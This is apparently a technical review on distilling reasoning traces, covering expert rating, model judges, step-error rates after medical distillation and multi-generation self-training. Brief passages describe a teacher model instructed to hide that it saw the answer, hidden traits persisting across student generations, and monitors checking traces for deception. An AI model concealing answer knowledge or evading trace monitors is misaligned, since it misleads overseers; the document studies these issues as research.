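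Zhang and colleagues' agreement and kappa figures for each criterion imply that the annotators used the less common label 22 to 25% of the time. That label was presumably "fails", yet all 1,000 traces had supposedly already passed every criterion. Either the sample included unfinished traces or the original review missed many flaws.

### How many traces to rate

A sample gives only an estimate of the error rate in the full set. In each row below, raters found flaws in 10% of a random sample.

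| Flawed traces | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Under 1% to 45% |
| 5 of 50 | 3% to 22% |
| 10 of 100 | 5% to 18% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 8% to 12% |

If raters find flaws in 10 of 100 sampled traces, a builder can conclude that probably fewer than half the traces in the full set are flawed, but not that the set meets a 10% limit. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many traces. The size of the full set hardly matters, so a sample of 100 gives about the same precision for a million traces as for 10,000. Even if raters find no flaws in 100 traces, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%.

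Comparisons need larger samples. Suppose raters find flaws in 10 of 100 original traces and 5 of 100 corrected traces from other questions. The difference of 5 points has a standard error of 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real drop from 10% to 5% four times out of five takes about 435 traces of each kind. Rating the original and corrected versions of the same traces usually takes fewer.

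Rating individual steps doesn't avoid this problem, because errors in the same trace tend to occur together. If *m* is the number of steps per trace and ρ is the correlation between labels within a trace, the effective number of labels is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For example, a hundred traces with ten steps each give 1,000 labels, but with a correlation of 0.2 these give about as much information as 360 independent labels.

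Some published samples are far too small to support precise claims. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians rated 12 pairs of traces, so changing a single rating would shift their agreement on a yes-or-no criterion by about eight percentage points.

### Did the ratings change the training data?

Experts may correct a training set, or they may only grade a sample of it or the finished model. Most published examples come from medicine and related fields. *Beyond Empathy* (Hu, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces 19,302 counselling dialogues with reasoning traces. A model filtered the traces, and professional counsellors evaluated the model trained on them. In *Med-Agentic* (Zhou, Sheng and Shen, 2026), clinicians did check the traces, which Gemini-3-Flash wrote for medical images.

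| Work | Raters | What they rated | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Five medically trained master's students | Traces for 130,146 questions | 8.45% edited by hand, 29.18% regenerated |
| Zheng and colleagues | 86 physicians | 14,982 candidate examples | Corrected examples for training a step judge |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two clinicians | 200 traces | 168 traces removed |
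| Hu and colleagues | Professional counsellors | The trained model | None |
| Moëll and colleagues | Mainly one clinician | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 100 cases | None |

Zheng and colleagues found that training their judge on physician-reviewed examples, rather than unreviewed ones, raised the share of wrong steps it caught by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on sound traces from 5.6% to 2.1%. This is good evidence that expert corrections can improve a judge, but it doesn't show that they would improve a student model.

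The clinicians' review in Zhou and colleagues' study had much less effect. The clinicians judged 186 of the 200 traces faithful, 11 borderline and 3 written with hindsight, meaning that the text showed prior knowledge of the diagnosis. The researchers removed those 3 and others from related images, 168 traces in total. Three in 200 is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. In a training pool of 29,992 examples, that range corresponds to about 90 to 1,300 such traces, so many may remain.

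Gemini-3-Flash was given the diagnosis before writing and was instructed to hide this. The clinicians could therefore spot a careless phrase that revealed it had been given the diagnosis, but they also couldn't tell whether the diagnosis had guided the choice of observations. Peng and colleagues' measurements suggest that such an instruction can even strengthen the answer's influence. Expert approval therefore doesn't make an answer-conditioned trace safe to train on.

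Experts can also supply the reasoning themselves. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes fine-tuning on clinician-annotated reasoning about rare diseases. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) extracted reasoning points from published case reports and used the model to be trained to join them into traces. By contrast, in *Lingshu* (2025), GPT-4o checked its own distilled traces, so the developers don't call them expert-verified.

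### What clinicians found in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

Moëll and colleagues' June 2025 study describes errors in enough detail to be useful for building a rubric. DeepSeek-R1 answered 93 of 100 medical exam questions correctly. A practicing clinician reviewed the seven wrong answers, and two other researchers added an analysis of reasoning errors. In several cases, the model identified the condition but chose the wrong treatment. In one, it rejected the standard treatment for a skin disease because the patient's iron level was normal, although the treatment can work even then. In another case, it fixed on a typical cause of vomiting in newborns and discounted the late onset, which made that cause less likely.

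The study also illustrates why one reviewer is not enough. According to one passage, the model correctly attributed a patient's flushing to niacin and ruled out a tumor, but according to another, its critical failure in the same case was blaming the flushing on a rare tumor. A second rater and an adjudicator would probably have caught the contradiction.

Wrong answers came with much longer reasoning, averaging 8,118 characters against 3,648 for right ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the comparison included only seven wrong answers. Harder questions may cause both longer reasoning and more errors. Moëll and colleagues suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for confidence in an answer.

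That would be a poor rule for filtering traces. If the lengths of the 93 right-answer traces followed a bell curve with the reported spread, about 24 would exceed the limit. The filter would discard far more right-answer traces than wrong-answer ones, and would probably remove the harder questions too. Length is better used to decide which traces an expert reads first.

The reviewers considered the reasoning behind the right answers sound, but their analysis focused on the seven wrong answers. It therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often traces with flawed reasoning reach the right answer.

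### Models in place of human raters

*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) uses experts to produce traces but not to rate them. An expert talks through a decision with a partner who knows enough to follow and asks about any gaps. The edited transcript becomes a trace. Zou and Xu tested this on judgments about fiction, comparing 20 traces from their own conversations with 20 that the same expert wrote alone.

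GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the 40 traces on five scales. Zou and Xu argue that human raters would tire and their ratings would drift, while anyone can repeat a model's ratings with the same prompt. Fatigue is a problem in large projects, but rating 40 traces at ten minutes each takes less than seven hours. A builder can keep sessions short and repeat a few traces to measure drift.

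On a scale for natural reasoning, the conversations averaged 4.80 and the solo traces 1.30. The rubric gave high scores for hesitation and self-correction, which speech contains and edited writing usually doesn't, so this gap was almost guaranteed. The solo traces scored higher for information density (4.07 against 3.02), and the other three differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The models' agreement is also hard to interpret. Zou and Xu used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. Alpha was −0.06 for natural reasoning, and they attribute this to scores that barely varied within each group. But if they had calculated it over all 40 traces, scores near 5 for one group and near 1 for the other would have given an alpha close to 1. They may have calculated it separately for each group, or the reported figure may be wrong.

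Reproducible ratings can still be wrong. Zou and Xu acknowledge that their three judge models may share biases from similar training data, and they did not fine-tune a model on the traces. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* sorted its 601 traces by hand, partly to avoid errors that a judge model might share.

Wang and colleagues make a better case for panels of models. Three copies of one open model, working together, located errors in olympiad mathematics better than several stronger models working alone. The gain probably came from one copy catching errors that another missed, so experts still have to find the errors that every copy misses.

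### Calibrating a model judge with experts

A builder can have experts rate a sample and use their ratings to test and adjust a model judge. Zhang and colleagues did this for the judge they used to reward their model during reinforcement learning. People with medical backgrounds labelled 3,000 responses on the same five criteria as before. The researchers used 2,000 to improve the judge's prompt and kept 1,000 for a final test. On those 1,000, the judge's kappa with the human labels rose from 0.655 with the original prompt to 0.909 with the improved one.

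The same approach works for filtering traces:

1. Two experts rate several hundred traces independently, and a third settles their disagreements.
2. The builder adjusts the judge's prompt on about two-thirds of these traces and tests it once on the rest.
3. The judge rates the full set.
4. Experts rate a fresh random sample of the traces that the judge accepted, to look for errors it misses.
5. The builder repeats the test whenever the teacher or the subject changes.

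The experts' agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians and a model grader made the same 1,296 judgments. The model's kappa was 0.86, and the physicians' averaged 0.81. But the physicians' kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether a response had applied the evidence properly. When experts disagree that much, their ratings aren't a firm standard for a judge, so people should decide such cases.

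The expert sample can also correct the judge's estimate of the error rate:

True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 17% of the full set, and in the expert sample it caught 80% of the flawed traces and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. The estimated share of flawed traces in the full set is then (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%.

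This estimate depends on how accurately the catch rate is measured. If the sample had ten flawed traces and the judge caught eight, the true catch rate could be from 44% to 97%, which puts the error rate between 8% and 21%. If the judge caught 80 out of 100, the range for the catch rate narrows to 71% to 87%. In a set where a tenth of the traces are flawed, experts would have to rate about 1,000 to find 100 flawed ones. A builder who can't have that many rated can have experts insert errors into sound traces instead, though this may overstate the catch rate.

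## Testing the fine-tuned model for inherited errors

A student model's reasoning can get worse even as its answers improve, so a builder has to compare its reasoning steps before and after training. Zhaoyang Jiang and colleagues did this for a medical model in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (May 2026).

### One student before and after distillation

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two traces for each of 10,178 training questions from MedQA-USMLE, a multiple-choice dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All 20,356 traces ended with the right answer. When the teacher got a question wrong five times in a row, the researchers showed it the answer. This produced 870 answer-conditioned traces (4.3%). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the full set and tested it on 1,273 other questions.

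The language model Kimi-K2.6 judged one trace per question, one step at a time. Each prompt contained the question, the options, the right answer and a single step, with instructions to ignore tone and check only the facts.

| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most probable output | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.1% |
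| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.106 |
| Steps per trace | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Step error rate, all steps pooled | 30.6% | 50.3% |

Every measure of the answers improved, but the steps got much worse. The average trace went from 5.6 sound steps and 2.4 faulty ones to 3.2 of each. The teacher's step error rate on the same questions was 17.3%.

In one example, the original and distilled students both chose the right option and also discussed a wrong one. The original student's step about the wrong option was correct, but the distilled student's step confused impaired urine dilution with impaired urine concentration.

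The judge marked a step as wrong if any claim in it was wrong, so the 50.3% rate doesn't mean half the medical claims were false. The rise is more reliable than either rate because the questions, the judge and the rule for splitting traces into steps stayed the same.

### Could the judge be responsible?

The distilled student wrote smoother prose and fewer numbered lists, which might have affected the judge. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in several ways. The last column shows the change averaged over questions, so longer traces don't count for more.

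| Comparison | Before | After | Average rise in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 30.6% | 50.3% | 16.1 (14.5 to 17.7) |
| Judge not shown the right answer | 28.8% | 46.2% | 14.2 (11.8 to 16.6) |
| Writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% | 18.6 (16.2 to 21.0) |
| Traces cut into pieces of equal length | 59.1% | 77.3% | 15.2 (12.4 to 17.9) |
| Only questions both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | 12.1 (10.2 to 14.1) |

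For the style swap, Kimi-K2.6 rewrote the original student's steps as prose and the distilled student's as numbered outlines. It also checked that the content was unchanged, so this test is not fully independent of the judge. The equal-length pieces have higher error rates because each contains more claims. Comparing only steps of similar length also left a gap of 17.4 points.

Two other judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, also found more errors after distillation, with increases of about eight points each. But they left 52 to 76% of the steps undecided. If all the undecided steps count as correct, the increases shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points, so these judges add little evidence that errors increased.

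Two clinicians provided stronger evidence by independently labelling 450 steps, 150 from each version of the student and 150 from the teacher, without knowing which model had written a step or how the judge had labelled it. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the steps, the student's error rate rose from 22.8% to 35.8% by one clinician's labels and from 23.7% to 36.6% by the other's. The teacher's error rates were 4.4% and 8.3%, respectively. The clinicians agreed on 81.6% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.56.

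If the steps were a simple random sample, a 13-point gap would have a standard error of about five points. The clinicians' labels therefore support the direction of the change but leave its size uncertain. Most of the errors the clinicians found were medically false claims rather than minor wording problems.

### Answer-conditioned traces and hedging

To see how much the 870 answer-conditioned traces contributed, the researchers trained another student without them. On the first 500 test questions, its step errors rose by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the main student. Leaving out these traces, which made up 4.3% of the training set, therefore reduced the increase by about a quarter.

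That share is striking, but the answer-conditioned traces came from the hardest questions, so the second student also saw fewer of those questions. Part of the difference could also be chance, because each student was trained only once. Replacing the answer-conditioned traces with answer-blind ones for the same questions would separate the effect of answer-conditioning from the effect of losing hard questions, though the teacher might not be able to write them.

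*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* found no consistent loss in its student models' performance on multiple-choice tests. In medicine, however, the damage appeared in the models' reasoning steps, which such tests don't score.

The overall rate of hedging (using words such as "may" or "likely") did not reveal the change either. It rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, while errors became much more common. If that rate is the share of steps with a hedge, the error rate among steps without one rose from about 21% to 41%. Hedges could still help a reader decide which steps to check first, because in both versions of the student, a step with a hedge was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than a step without one.

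The distilled student could still express caution. Jiang and colleagues found a pattern in its later layers that controlled hedging words, and tried protecting those layers during training. The step error rate, as measured using Kimi-K2.6, was almost the same with the protection (43.7%) as without it (44.3%).

### Why the student made more errors than its teacher

Comparing the error rates of the teacher, the student before training and the student after training helps show whether the student has inherited an error. Inheritance moves the student's rate towards the teacher's, as it did with the missing list items in *ErrOPD*.

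The medical student model's error rate instead rose from 30.6% to 50.3% after training on traces from a teacher with an error rate of 17.3%. The teacher's rate was measured on the test questions, so the rate in the training traces may differ. But even if every step in the answer-conditioned traces were wrong and the other traces had the teacher's usual rate, the whole training set would have an error rate of about 21%. Copying errors at that rate should have made the student more accurate.

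The researchers attribute this to the student learning to write like an expert without the knowledge to support each claim. For example, a teacher might correctly rule out a disease because an essential symptom is missing. The student learns to imitate that step, then rules out another disease because a common but non-essential symptom is missing. The faulty step looks like a valid one, and the final answer may still be right because the disease it ruled out was an incorrect option anyway.

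The student needed little new knowledge to improve its answers. Distillation corrected 159 wrong majority votes and made 40 right ones wrong. In 123 of the 159 corrected cases, the right option had been the original student's second choice. Step errors increased even on questions where the original student's first choice had been right.

A simpler explanation is that the distilled student picks an answer first and then generates reasoning to justify it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability the student assigned to its eventual answer before writing any reasoning. That probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation, and the student settled on its answer later in the trace. These results count against the simple version of the explanation, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the full cause.

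Their experiment also lacked a student trained on its own correct traces, a comparison that would show how much of the damage comes from imitating a different model. To trace individual wrong steps, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how likely the teacher and the original student each were to write a given sentence of the distilled model's output. If the wrong steps resemble the original student's writing, training has probably made an old weakness more common. If they resemble the teacher's, it becomes more plausible that the distilled model is imitating the teacher without understanding.

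### Other students and subjects

The researchers also tried other students and tests. The first two rows of accuracies are majority votes and the rest are single answers.

| Student and test | Answer accuracy (%) | Step error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a weaker teacher, MedQA | 74.7 → 78.8 | 30.6 → 41.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 78.9 → 86.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
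| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical exams) | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (harder patient cases) | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |

Larger students were harmed less. Averaged by question, the rise was 3.9 points for Qwen3-14B and 5.2 for Qwen3-32B. The weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, also caused less harm than DeepSeek-V3.2, even though 11% of Qwen3-14B's traces were answer-conditioned. Its traces may have been easier for the student to follow because the two models belong to the same family, but the experiment doesn't test that.

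Mistral-7B seems to be the exception, since its answers and steps both improved. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it had so little medical knowledge that the traces helped it more than they hurt it. However, after distillation the judge couldn't classify 14.9% of its steps as right or wrong, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps were wrong, its step error rate would be about 57%, the same as before training.

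The researchers trained separate students on mathematics and science. The step error rate hardly changed on the science test, which has short explanations closely tied to the answer. The researchers treat mathematics as a different case from medicine because the teacher's mathematics traces had a higher error rate (8.8%) than the original student's. But the mathematics student ended at 11.3%, above its teacher's rate, so copying doesn't fully explain that result either.

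They conclude that the risk is greatest when checking a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked and the student is good enough to imitate that explanation. By this reasoning, a student that comments on sales tables is also at some risk, since "no clear trend" can be right even if the student's claims about costs or profit are wrong.

### Whether the student can continue a sound trace

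If students imitate reasoning they can't follow, identifying such traces before training would help. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test called prefix recovery, which gives a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and samples four continuations from each point. The recovery score is the share of the 12 continuations that reach the right answer.

Average recovery on the same 1,000 mathematics solutions was 71.0% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Half of the solutions were "fragile", meaning that the smallest model had a low chance of success on them. That model recovered from 48.0% of the starting points in the fragile half and 94.0% in the other. The gap between the halves was 66 percentage points when the model saw a quarter of the solution and 23 when it saw three-quarters.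 A fragile solution therefore often has a difficult transition early, which a builder could break into smaller steps.

The scores come from students before distillation, although the paper's subtitle refers to distilled models. They also reflect only final answers, so a continuation with a false step could pass. Every starting point was correct, so the test doesn't measure whether a student can recover from an error. A builder could test this by changing one number in a starting point and checking whether the student recovers.

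Li and colleagues also found that training on the teacher's token probabilities helped small students most. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gained 4.3 points on competition mathematics, while the 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing. They recommend this more expensive training when recovery varies widely from trace to trace. Their evidence comes from only a few model sizes, so a small trial is worth running first.

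### A before-and-after test

The same approach works for any subject in which someone can judge the steps:

1. Choose test questions that are not in the training set. Include some with several requirements and some harder than the training questions.
2. Generate traces from the original model, the new student, a control student trained on the uncleaned traces and, if possible, the teacher. Use the same prompts, length limit and sampling settings for all of them.
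3. Split every trace by the same rule, remove the models' names and shuffle the steps. Use one judge with one prompt throughout, and have experts check a sample of its labels.
4. Calculate the change for each question, then the average change and its interval.
5. Report answer accuracy, step error rate, calibration and the share of requirements met separately. Also report how many traces are complete and how many steps the judge couldn't decide.
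6. Read the traces for questions that changed from right to wrong.

The control student is needed to judge the cleaning. Suppose the step error rate is 30% for the original model, 50% for the control and 44% for the student trained on cleaned traces. Cleaning then prevented six points of the increase, and distillation caused the remaining 14. Without the control, the builder would see only the 14-point rise and might blame the cleaning.

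Comparing question by question makes the test more precise. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the results for question *i* after and before training, then dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, and with *n* questions the 95% interval is approximately

average of d ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of d) / √n

For example, suppose a student answers 365 of 500 questions correctly before training and 380 afterwards, with 60 answers changing from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong. The improvement is 3 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. If the builder ignored which answers changed, the standard error would be 2.8. Even with the smaller standard error, the interval runs from −1 to 7 points, so the student may not have improved. For step errors, Jiang and colleagues typically got intervals of about 2.5 points either way with 500 questions.

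These intervals account for variation from the choice of questions, but not for randomness in training. In *TraceForge*, one student model's score on a coding test ranged from 33.5 to 66.5 across saved versions from a single training run. A builder should therefore test several saved versions and, where possible, train with more than one random seed.

Experts with little time should look at the later steps first. In the original medical student model's traces, the error rate was 8.9% in the first fifth of a trace and 46.0% in the last fifth.

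*Distillation Traps and Guards* offers a practical method for the final item on the list. The researchers first read a small set of failures by hand, then used a language model to find similar ones and revised their categories as they went. This can reveal kinds of error that the original rubric missed.

### When people or programs use the traces

A doctor may read a student model's trace to decide whether to trust the answer, and could remember a false claim about kidneys even if the answer was right. This harm can occur whether or not the model used the claim to reach its answer.

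Developers also check traces for signs of unsafe plans or deception. If half of all steps contained an honest mistake, a monitor that examines suspicious steps would have more of them to sort through. Jiang and colleagues raise this concern but didn't test a monitor, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The third use is as training text for another student. Keeping only traces with correct final answers would remove some errors, but the distilled medical student's step error rate was still 40.5% on the 943 questions it answered correctly. The next student would therefore train on traces with more than twice the first teacher's error rate. The experiment stopped after one generation, so it is unknown whether the next student's own error rate would rise further.

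### Reuse over several generations

The closest measurement comes from mathematics. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds. One filter kept every solution with a correct answer. A stricter filter also recalculated the arithmetic and checked for contradictory or impossible quantities, and in the first round it rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers.

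| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and checked steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

After one round, the stricter filter looked slightly worse than the ordinary one, and its benefit became clear only later. A single round of testing could therefore lead a builder to choose the wrong filter.

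The unfiltered comparison is less fair because that student trained on one solution per problem, about a sixth as many examples as the answer-filtered student had in the first round. Zhang also limited test answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of the original model's reasoning, so part of the improvement could come from learning to finish sooner.

*RL-STaR* (2024) predicts that wrong steps become rarer as this kind of training continues, even when solutions are filtered only by their answers, but its proof depends on simplifying assumptions. In Zhang's experiment with answer-only filtering, the share of correct-answer solutions that passed the step checks stayed flat or fell.

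Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four models on their own programs for five rounds, and all four got worse whichever filter was used. On one test, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B fell from 37.2% to 4.3% without a filter, to 9.8% when programs had to compile, and to 12.2% when the model scored its own work. They prove that self-review becomes useless once the model approves everything it is likely to write, but it did better than the compile check on this test and worse on another.

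In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a close relative of that model for five rounds without filtering, and its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 41.5%. Each round was one pass over 4,656 programs, while Song and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps on 5,000 programs. Gentler training may explain the difference in results, but neither group tested that.

The improvement masked a drop in the average number of structurally different correct programs in 64 attempts at a task, from 12.8 to 8.5. Such a loss isn't inevitable. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reports that, with an answer filter, single-attempt accuracy improved over repeated rounds while the chance of at least one success in 20 or 50 attempts stayed fairly stable.

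Some of the loss of variety in these experiments may be an accident of their setup. *Break Step* (2026) traced a rapid loss of varied wording in seven models to reusing the same random seeds in every generation. All seven kept their variety with independent seeds, so a builder should use new seeds for each generation.

In medicine, the evidence over several generations comes from records rather than reasoning traces. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained each generation only on the previous generation's unfiltered text. Two physicians then edited 100 hospital discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They kept 59.1% of the first generation's text, 47.7% of the second's and less than 22% of the third's and fourth's. Every generation started from the original model, so the decline came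 from the text, not from repeatedly training one model. Mixing in real records slowed the decline in related tests.

Hidden traits can also persist through a chain of students. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait weakened sharply in the first student and then more slowly over the next nine generations. Its effect on behavior kept about 86% of its strength per generation at first and about 93% later. The paper's estimates for 30 or 100 generations are extrapolations.

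*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) gives a simple model of errors that a checker never catches. If accepted errors return as training text and raise the rate of such errors by 10% each round, a 5% rate becomes 8% after five rounds. The 10% is invented, and in the model these errors can also decline if training on corrected examples helps with similar cases.

A builder who wants another student can avoid much of this uncertainty by training it on the first teacher's checked traces instead of the first student's output. If only the first student's traces are available, the builder should repeat the before-and-after test in every generation and compare each student with both the first model and its immediate predecessor. A rise of three points per generation may be too small to notice each time, but it adds up to 15 points after five generations.
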